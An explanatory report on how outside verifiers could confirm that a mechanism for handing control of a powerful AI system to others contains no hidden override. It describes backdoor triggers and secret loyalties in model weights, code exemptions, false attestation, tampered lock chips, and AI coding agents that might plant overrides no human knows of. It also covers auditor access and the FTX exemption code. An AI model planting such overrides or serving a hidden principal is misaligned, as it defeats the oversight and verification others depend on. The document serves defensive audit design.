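# Verifying that an AI handover mechanism contains no hidden override or backdoor

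## What a handover mechanism is and where an override could hide

A handover mechanism is a technical arrangement meant to transfer control of a powerful AI system from the organization that holds it, the controlling project, to other people once stated conditions are met. The project might be a company, a government program or a coalition of states. It has promised to give up control, and the mechanism is meant to force it to keep that promise. A hidden override is any undisclosed means by which the project could stop, reverse or bypass the transfer. A backdoor is an override that sits inside code, hardware or a model's weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and works only for those who know of it. Outside verifiers, such as rival states, partner governments or a legislature, do not control the project and must decide whether to believe that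 it has kept no override.

### Why a project would bind itself

Such mechanisms respond to a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's AI systems would speed up AI research, its lead would compound, and it might soon be able to automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries and block competitors. It could then give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. Forethought does not forecast this outcome, which depends heavily on how fast and how concentrated progress turns out to be, and nobody knows that yet.

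A project heading for that position has reasons to limit its own power in advance. Other countries may steal its model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or strike its data centers, and a believable promise to step back makes them less tempted to do so. The note also favors an interim arrangement with an end date, because people will design a better permanent government for a world with AGI once they have had time to think and AI to help them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, similarly advised that a project run by the US government plan the end state from the start. Its leaders need a way to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation, which may prove impossible.

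A project makes its promise while it still needs others for chips, staff, money or peace, but must keep it later, when it may need nobody. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about binding AI systems to treaties, describes the fear among states that lag in AI that a leading state could promise to share the benefits, then go back on its promise once the capability gap had grown large.

A mechanism can answer that fear only if other people can inspect it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and a credible commitment as one that others believe. A commitment can be binding without being credible. If only the builder understands the mechanism, outsiders can't tell whether it contains a hidden override. Rivals then have the same reasons as before to steal or attack, so a project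 gains little by honestly leaving an override out. A
 project that secretly included one can still back out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure others about its use of powerful AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the problems that still need solving.

### An AI model as enforcer

Some handover terms fit a simple rule, such as a calendar date. Others require judgment, such as deciding whether a legitimate successor body has formed and can take over. An enforcement model is a trained AI model that makes this judgment and acts on it.

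In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) proposed that groups with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. This would address the commitment problem, in which two sides would both prefer a deal but neither can trust the other to honor it later. To keep the interpretation of the deal stable, an institution could store the agreed judge in digital form and start a fresh copy for every hard case, so that its values don't shift with experience. Operators could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If the verdicts differed, something other than the evidence would be influencing them.

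Finnveden and colleagues also asked how to test such a system's loyalty. Testers can simulate many situations and watch what the system does, but a disloyal system might behave well except on inputs that testers cannot produce. Their example is the two prime factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to recognize. A builder who picked the primes could use them as a password that no tester would type. They suggest supervising the system whenever an unprecedented input of this kind appears, or reading its internal computations directly. Verifying a handover is harder than the case they consider, in which an institution checks its own systems with testers it trusts, because outside verifiers face a builder who may be the adversary.

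*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which an AI agent would obey the state that deploys it unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. In the simplest design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might violate, considers their plausible readings and, if the text is unclear, consults other applicable law or the rulings of an arbitral body. It then estimates how likely a breach is and refuses if the risk exceeds the level the treaty allows. A handover requires more than refusal, because the enforcement model has to move control away from the project against the project's wishes.

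According to the article, a developer could deliberately bias the model's legal answers through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), hidden prompts or filters on its output. Publishing the prompt and the treaty text would help, but other parties would still need to confirm that the deployed agent uses them and continues to do so. The agent's written reasons are not sufficient evidence either. In experiments the article reports, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law and then fail to apply it.

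Making such a device too strong may also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to make commitments could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion and brinkmanship. If nobody can stop an enforcement model, it will keep acting even when it misapplies the terms. Designers will therefore want an emergency brake, which is an override. It need not be hidden, because the terms can disclose it, name the people who may use it and specify what happens afterwards.

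### Keys and locks

A threshold key is split among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to a coalition in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. If the technique proves feasible, each founding member would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to consent to decryption. The note suggests nine founders, so six would have to consent. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Both measures guard against the United States taking full control of the data centers after the project has created AGI. The draft treaty is explicitly interim, and definitive arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045,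 whichever came sooner.

The key controls who can start the system, but little else. Once the holders have decrypted the weights, anyone who copies the weights from the machine's memory no longer needs the holders to run the system.

A hardware lock builds the rules into the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor can check how the chip is used and enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set and update those rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects the main difficulties to be designing and verifying the secure processor and designing the enclosure.

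These devices make more sense together. An enforcement model can weigh evidence about the terms, but whoever runs the machines could replace it with a more compliant model. A lock prevents that replacement but cannot assess whether an election was fair. The key is meant to stop the project from moving the stored weights to a building without locks, which neither of the other devices prevents.

### A hypothetical case

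The following invented case gives the checks something specific to apply to. A controlling project runs a very capable AI system on 2,000 accelerators, which are specialized AI chips, in one sealed data center. The project has promised to hand the system to a successor council once voters have elected the council and its members have taken office. An enforcement model runs on the same accelerators, and every command to the main system passes through it. The weights of both models are stored encrypted, under a key that works only if five of nine holders cooperate. A lock chip beside each accelerator blocks any software the parties have not approved.

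If everyone is honest, events run like this:

1. Five key holders release the key when the data center starts up.
2. The lock chips check the software, let it load, and send the verifiers a signed statement of what they loaded, a procedure known as remote attestation.
3. The enforcement model reads the evidence about the election and passes on the project's commands for as long as the terms allow.
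4. When it judges that the council has taken office, it cancels the project's credentials and accepts the council's.

Pulling the plug gains the project nothing, since the main system stops along with the enforcement model.

If the project wanted to cheat, the simplest way would be to add a line to the ordinary code around the enforcement model that lets commands from one account skip the model. The line could be disguised as a maintenance mode. Even if the code contains no such line today, the project may still have an update right, which is permission to install new versions, and could use it to add the line the night before the handover. The project could instead train the enforcement model to conclude that the council has not taken office whenever a certain phrase appears in the evidence. It could also train the model to favor the project generally.

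An override could also lie outside the approved software. With false attestation, the verifiers receive a statement naming the approved software while the machines run something else. An altered lock chip might look like the rest but let through any program that carries a mark known to the project. If a hundred accelerators are enough to run the main system, the project has to alter only a hundred lock chips. Someone may also have kept a spare key when the nine holders received their parts, and the five-of-nine rule would not bind whoever has it. Finally, the project may have saved a copy of the main system before the building was sealed, and may run it elsewhere without a lock.

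| Place for an override | Claim that verifiers would have to check |
|---|---|
| Exemption in the code | Every command to the main system passes through the enforcement model, whatever the account, mode or input |
| Update right | The project cannot change software, rules or weights without the approvals that the parties agreed |
| Trigger or secret loyalty in the weights | No input makes the enforcement model favor the project, and the model has no undisclosed aim of doing so |
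| False attestation | The software and weights now running are the ones that the verifiers examined |
| Altered chip | All 2,000 lock chips match the approved design |
| Spare key | Nobody can decrypt the weights without five of the nine holders |
| Second copy | No usable copy of the main system exists outside the sealed data center |

The project needs only one of these routes, but the verifiers have to close all of them. The claims also depend on one another. Even a flawless review of the code is useless if different code is running, and a statement about what is running can be trusted no more than the chip that signed it. Some claims are harder to verify than others. Inspectors can read the code and open some of the chips. But a claim about the weights covers every input the model could receive, which is far more than anyone can test. And searching one data center can't establish that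 no spare key or second copy exists anywhere in the world.

An individual executive, a junior engineer or an AI system could also plant an override without the involvement of the project's leadership as a whole. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, single out executives as a risk. Senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. Junior engineers work directly with training data and weights. AI systems also do much of the building. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's own model wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged as of November 2026, and humans there reviewed about 0.0001% of AI agents' activity or less. (Their "handoff" is the delegation of AI research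 to AI, not the transfer of power.) An agent that helped to write a handover mechanism could leave an override that no human at the project knows of, so staff who sincerely denied that one existed would be wrong.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Several of the claims depend on whether two files are identical. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The defense they find most promising is to compute checksums of the weights and sign each saved version of the model during development. This requires three standard cryptographic tools.

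A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used standard, always yields 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Verifiers who test the enforcement model on Monday can record the hash of its weights and compare it with the hash of whatever is in storage on Friday.

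A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to make them. The RSA signature scheme works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 2, the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the file's hash. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. In the hypothetical case, the lock chips accept new software only with the right signatures, so the update right belongs to whoever holds the private keys.

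A cryptographic commitment fixes a statement without revealing it. Say the auditors choose 14 March for a surprise inspection. They write down the date followed by a long random number, hash the two together and publish the hash. On the day, they reveal both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the auditors did not change the date. The random number keeps the date secret, because without it the project could hash all 365 dates in the year and find the match. The project can also commit to its training data and weights before it learns which parts the auditors want to examine.

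Hashes, signatures and commitments tie a check to a particular object. A project can hash, sign and commit to a backdoored model while accurately identifying the file, so these methods don't show whether the model has a backdoor.

### Triggers and secret loyalties

In the simplest kind of backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response during training. For example, the attacker could train the enforcement model to answer that the council has not taken office whenever an election report contains the words "pending final review". The trigger produces the response directly, so the model needs no representation of whom it serves.

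*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as having a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker specifies a behavior in a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but a goal in a secret loyalty. To pursue that goal, the model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action.

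Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes two dimensions along which Kwon and colleagues place such models. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing the situation itself. Action breadth ranges from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful. The "pending final review" backdoor is narrow on both. A model that is broad on both would read each election report with the project's interests in mind and find a respectable reason for delay whenever one was available, such as a disputed count or a member who had not yet taken the oath. Each verdict might look defensible on its own. A model that waits for a password and then uses its own judgment falls in between.

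Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties for study. These models covertly favor a particular politician under specific conditions. It is less certain that broad loyalties exist. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. Later in the year, Pistillo and colleagues described models that were getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognizing when they were being evaluated. A model would need both abilities to keep a broad loyalty hidden from an audit.

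The number of possible triggers is practically unlimited, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the number of plausible principals is limited, and testers can check them one at a time. In a handover, the list starts with the controlling project and the people who run it. Testing for loyalty to each one takes more work than trying a suspected trigger, because testers have to compare the model's conduct across many situations and separate favoritism from noise. If a password activates the loyalty, the model may show no favoritism until somebody enters it.

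## Choosing the auditors, their access and the standard of proof

A controlling project can pass an audit with its override still in place if it appoints a friendly auditor, limits what the auditor may read, or cuts the damaging pages from the report. The other parties therefore need to settle who checks the mechanism, and on what terms, while the project still depends on their cooperation.

### Appointing and paying the auditors

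The nearest existing practice is outside review of safety at AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that reviewers should have expertise, including knowledge of how tests of AI models go wrong, and should be independent, with no shares in the company and no reliance on it for money. Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

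In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, can revoke whatever authority it grants.

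Funding auditors raises similar problems. Anthropic would like governments or a pool of contributors to fund its evaluators eventually, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026). Neither funding source exists yet, so Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. The research nonprofit Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

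The parties due to receive power in the handover could appoint the auditors, and the project could pay the full cost into an independent account before work starts. The project could reasonably reject a candidate on security grounds, but without a limit on rejections, it could keep refusing people until only the ones it liked were left.

A law can make audits compulsory. Illinois enacted the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't cancel such an audit the way it can end a contract with an auditor. But a national government running its own AI project might be able to change the law. An annual audit could also miss an override that someone added the week after.

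### One auditor, a panel or the public

With a single auditor, fewer people can leak secrets, and the same methods can be applied everywhere. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, with access to their most capable internal models. But someone trying to cheat then has only one organization to bribe, pressure or fool.

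A panel that includes rivals has members who strongly want to find an override. VentureBeat reported on an earlier exercise in which two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models. Anthropic's explanation was that there are too many possible test scenarios for any one team to explore.

How much a panel adds depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of three auditors, working independently, has a 50% chance of finding a particular override. There is an 87.5% chance that at least one finds it, but only a 50% chance that at least two do. A panel that reports only what a majority has found would be no better at finding the override than one auditor. Suppose each auditor also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest project. At least one will do so 27% of the time, and a majority less than 3%. It makes sense to let any member start an investigation and publish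 a dissent, but to require more agreement before the panel declares that the project cheated. Real auditors share methods and blind spots, so the benefit of adding members is smaller than in this example.

Open scrutiny would let anyone examine the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without a standard to apply, an auditor can only give an opinion, which others can judge only if they see the evidence. Handover audits have the same weakness because there is no agreed test for the absence of a secret loyalty. However, Anthropic says that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Publishing the enforcement model's weights would also let outsiders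 search for inputs that fool it, and not all of them would report what they found.

The parties could publish the handover terms, the ordinary code and the audit methods, and show the weights and security details only to the panel. A country with no seat on the panel could then at least check the public part itself.

### What auditors get to see today

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four assessors:

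- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

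In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks that Goodfire's role looks like contract work and that the program as a whole falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research describes its own access as "scoped" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of three of the arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
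|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
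| Company's power over the report | No veto; Anthropic can require cuts in agreed categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request cuts of non-public material; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | The access it really received | How cuts and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |
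| Source | Akinai | Mowshowitz | Transluce |

Auditors with deep access find things that outsiders would miss. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR also disagreed with the company publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

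Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A legislature verifying a handover on those terms would have to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

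The scope of OpenAI's arrangements was in dispute within weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Outside researchers quoted in the article thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

Some of these restrictions are reasonable for a safety review but would defeat a handover audit. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because they are valuable to competitors and usually matter little to risk, though staff can approve exceptions. If a project knew in advance which category of information its auditors could not see, it could hide the override there. At least one trusted auditor therefore needs access to every category, even if the parties tightly control who that person is and what they can disclose.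 Someone outside the project should also decide which passages to cut from the report.

Apollo's terms also bar its team from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team establishes it independently. This protects against gossip and misunderstanding. But if an engineer told handover auditors about an override, the same rule would let the project block publication by refusing to confirm it, at least until the auditors found the override themselves. The auditors therefore need permission to report that they have received a serious allegation, without naming the engineer.

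Auditors need access to more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which testing the final version can't reveal. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made a related point about the software that surrounds an AI agent, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Auditors who tested only the enforcement model would miss an exemption in that software, such as the maintenance mode in the hypothetical case. What they learn from the model also depends on whether they may read its weights or only query it.

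### How much proof is enough

Reviewers of AI companies often accept a conclusion but reject the case for it. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR accepted the claim anyway, partly because its own tests showed that the model lacked the necessary abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with a later report that the risk was low. However, Akinai reports that they did not expect Anthropic's method to detect a high risk reliably if one existed.

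A handover audit can't rely on the argument that the model is too weak to do harm, because the project is assumed to be powerful. An auditor who reports "we found no override" should therefore also state how likely the search was to find one if it existed. A good way to measure this is to have a separate team plant known overrides in copies of the system and count how many the auditors catch. If they catch eight of ten, a clean result is some evidence that there is no override, though the project may be better at hiding overrides than the team that planted them.

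The parties also need to decide who bears the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, but here the project being audited controls most of the evidence. If the project refuses to open a room or has lost a log, the auditors should mark the relevant claim as unverified, so that it can't pass the audit by withholding or losing evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish quick audits from rigorous ones. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. AAL-4, the highest level, requires continuous verification that remains reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A handover requires AAL-4 because the verifiers assume that the builder may cheat. In the hypothetical case, auditors would have to be present from before the enforcement model's training until the council had taken office.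 They would choose their own samples and compare the project's records with evidence that the project did not produce, such as suppliers' delivery records. Anthropic and OpenAI still control much of what their evaluators see or publish, so neither company's arrangement provides AAL-4 assurance.

### Deterring a cheat who needs to succeed once

Verifiers who can't be certain of finding an override might still make hiding one too risky. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for a party that will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but not if it is likely enough to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) presents protocols that guarantee a minimum chance of catching such a party, and these can be much more efficient than protocols that prevent all cheating.

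In its simplest form, the argument is that cheating isn't worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. Suppose a company could save $50 million by secretly skipping a safety check, and would lose $1 billion if caught. Any chance of detection above 5% makes the check worth doing. The chance of detection also grows if the company has to cheat repeatedly. If it cheats every month and has a 5% chance of being caught each time, it has about a 71% chance of being caught within two years.

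Punishment is a much weaker deterrent in a handover. Suppose keeping control is worth $10 trillion to the project, and the worst available punishment is the loss of everything it owns, worth $1 trillion. Even if detection were certain, the project would lose only a tenth of what it gained. A hidden override may also do nothing until the handover, so verifiers would have no earlier uses to catch.

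The calculation changes if verifiers find the override before they commit power to the project, because the project then incurs the penalty *L* and also loses the prize *G*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*). With the figures above, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, which is demanding but below 100%. If they find it only after the project controls the economy and the armed forces, nobody may be able to impose a penalty, in which case *L* is zero and the risk of detection doesn't deter cheating.

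The other parties should finish the audit before they supply the last chips, shut down their own AI programs or otherwise give up their leverage. They can also commit in stages, which gives auditors more chances to find a backdoor. But a patient cheat would behave well until the final stage, and each stage makes the project harder to punish. Staging helps only if the other parties hold back something the project needs, such as enough key shares to stop it from restarting the system.

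Even a 91% chance of detection deters only a project that estimates its odds realistically. A leader who is convinced that the successor council would be a disaster may value the override at far more than $10 trillion, or may be overconfident about hiding it. An engineer acting alone faces different gains and penalties than the organization does. The threat of punishment may also not be credible if the punishers would lose access to valuable AI by carrying it out. Deterrence can therefore supplement a search for overrides but can't replace it.

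### Anomalies and false alarms

Complex systems produce anomalies even when everyone is honest. If the parties wait until one appears to decide whether it matters, they will disagree over whether it is a glitch or proof of a backdoor. They can avoid some of this dispute by listing in advance which anomalies matter. For the hypothetical data center, the list might include a hash that doesn't match the approved file, a gap in the access log, a lock chip with a broken seal, a command that reached the main system without passing through the enforcement model, and a refusal to let an auditor into a room.

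One anomaly should start an investigation but not settle it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects hide an override, and a check flags 90% of those and 20% of the 900 honest projects. That makes 90 true alarms and 180 false ones, so a flagged project has a one-in-three chance of hiding an override. If a second, independent check has the same error rates, 81 projects with an override and 36 honest ones fail both, and the chance rises to 69%. The second check adds much less if a single software bug could have set off both alarms.

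Rivals will also interpret the same alarm differently. A government that initially saw a 50% chance that the project was cheating would raise that to 82% after the first alarm. More evidence might bring the two views together, but the parties can't count on it. They can more easily agree on what happens after an alarm than on how likely it is that the project is cheating.

An honest explanation usually has consequences that auditors can check. If the project attributes a mismatched hash to a routine update, it should be able to produce the signed approval and the new file, and the auditors should be able to compute the same hash from that file. Errors that consistently favor the project are more suspicious than errors that vary in direction. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative, and reported this as a flaw in the presentation of the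 evidence. One such error is weak evidence of deceit, but a dozen in the same direction would be stronger evidence. Auditors also have to watch for a project that deliberately triggers harmless alarms so that people stop investigating them.

Escalation needs deadlines and a final authority outside the project. Transluce can take disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. All of these people belong to OpenAI or its linked foundation. In a handover, the project might have 24 hours to explain an anomaly to the auditors, after which the whole panel and then the other parties would learn of it. Further transfers of power to the project would pause automatically from the first hour. If the auditors confirmed an override, they would announce its existence at once but withhold the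 details until someone had disabled it, because anyone who can reach the system could use a published override.

### When access becomes influence

Auditors with enough access to expose cheating may also have enough to do harm. Someone who can read the weights might steal them, and someone who can alter files might plant a backdoor for another government. An auditor whose signature is necessary for the handover could demand concessions before signing. Outsiders might also try to reach the project through the auditor. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents that year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. Later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

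The company can also influence its evaluators. Those who want to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company, which may be a future employer or buyer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Most of these dangers call for limits on what auditors can do with the material, and few justify withholding it. Auditors can work on copies, inside the project's building, on machines that can't send anything out. Hashes taken before and after each visit would show whether anyone had changed the originals. Anthropic limits its arrangement to a small METR team under an enforceable contract and keeps that team's work separate from the rest of METR. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. To prevent extortion, the terms can name substitute auditors and require anyone who withholds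 a signature to give reasons the rest of the panel can examine.

A rival state's expert who spends six months studying the system will go home knowing more about how to build one, and the project may cite that risk to keep the expert out. As a compromise, the rival could choose a specialist from a neutral country, who would see everything but report only whether each claim holds. The rival would then have to trust the specialist, and perhaps also the specialist's equipment, since there may be no chip that both sides trust.

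## Checking the code and who may change it

Once auditors have access, the ordinary software around the enforcement model is the easiest part of a handover mechanism to examine. This software reads the model's verdict, passes on or blocks commands, requests the key holders' shares and installs updates. Unlike a model's weights, it has source code that people can read. An override can still be hard to find there, as it was at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before its collapse in 2022.

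### What an auditor of FTX would have had to read

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money, and its software automatically sold the positions of any customer whose collateral fell too low. Alameda Research, a trading firm controlled by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was exempt. On July 31, 2019, Bankman-Fried said publicly that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". According to Fortune (2023), prosecutors showed that FTX's chief technology officer, Gary Wang, had approved code that same day allowing Alameda unlimited negative balances. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the ruling that upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, Judge Parker (2026) recounts Wang's testimony that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" into the code.

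The exemption took very little code. *The FTX trial, day four*, by Molly White, describes the exhibits shown to the jury. An engineer had added a field called "allow_negative" to the table of accounts, and flagged accounts could skip the check that a customer had enough money to withdraw. Wang later added one condition to the line that decided whether to liquidate an account, so that flagged accounts never qualified. An auditor who read that line would have learned that some accounts were exempt, but not which ones. The database held the names, along with Alameda's borrowing limit of about $65 billion.

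Searching the database for Alameda's name would not have been enough either. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), alleged in its complaint against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, that he moved about $8 billion of Alameda's debt, along with the flag and the exemption from liquidation, to an account with no obvious link to the firm. The CFTC also alleged that the exemption was coded in several, sometimes redundant, ways. If so, an auditor who had one removed might have left another working.

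Some of this code had an innocent origin. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), Singh's negative-balance feature first applied to non-trading accounts, to record money owed to FTX. At the trial, the defense suggested that Alameda needed to borrow briefly while converting dollars into other currencies. White notes that this did not explain a $65 billion limit. An auditor who finds an exemption should ask whether the stated reason requires it to be so large.

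In the hypothetical data center, auditors would need the source code, its full history of changes, the live settings and the list of accounts. They would trace every route by which a command can reach the main system and find out who can satisfy each condition along the way. They should also check where any status display gets its data. FTX's website showed an insurance fund's balance, but White describes code that calculated changes in that balance from trading volume and a random number. A project could similarly build the verifiers' dashboard to show made-up data.

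### From source code to a running program

Before a computer can run source code, a compiler translates it into machine code, which is very hard for people to read. A project could therefore show auditors clean source code but install a program compiled from different code.

Reproducible builds address this problem. A build is reproducible if independent parties who use the same source, tools and instructions get exactly the same file, which they can confirm by comparing hashes. Builds often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists the usual causes, including timestamps, folder names, the order in which the computer lists files, and random numbers. Developers can remove most of these. In May 2026 the Linux distribution Debian began blocking new packages that others cannot reproduce (Gevers, *Re: bits from the release team*, 2026), though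 it still allows exceptions.

Old software is harder to rebuild. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined apps from a catalog of free Android software. It found that 83% could be rebuilt and that 94% of those came out identical, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice. Missing dependencies (other software that an app needs) caused 76% of the failures. Handover auditors should therefore store a copy of every tool and library when they first approve the code. They also can't leave out components that are hard to reproduce, because a single component that nobody can reproduce breaks the guarantee, according to *Kettle* (2026).

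Reproducible builds protect users only if someone actually rebuilds the software. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent verifiers, even for important software that is already reproducible. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a tool that automatically refuses to install a Debian package unless enough independent rebuilders have reproduced it. Lock chips could apply a similar rule, but agreement among builders can be misleading.

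Suppose the project publishes version 12 of the gate program, which forwards or blocks commands, and its hash begins 9c41. Three builders compile the source. Anna and Boris get 9c41, but Chen gets e7a0. A majority vote would approve the program, although Chen's result might be the only clean one. The builders should investigate instead:

1. They compare hashes of everything that went into each build, including the compiler, libraries and settings.
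2. Chen repeats the build on a clean machine to rule out a fault.
3. If the hashes still differ, the builders compare the two programs piece by piece with a tool such as diffoscope, which locates differences between files.

The only difference may be a date that Chen's compiler recorded. In that case, Chen fixes the date, rebuilds, gets 9c41, and the version passes. But suppose Anna and Boris used a ready-made compiler supplied by the project, while Chen got the same compiler elsewhere. The comparison shows that Anna's and Boris's programs contain extra instructions to forward every command from one account. Nothing in the source code accounts for those instructions, so the project's compiler must have inserted them.

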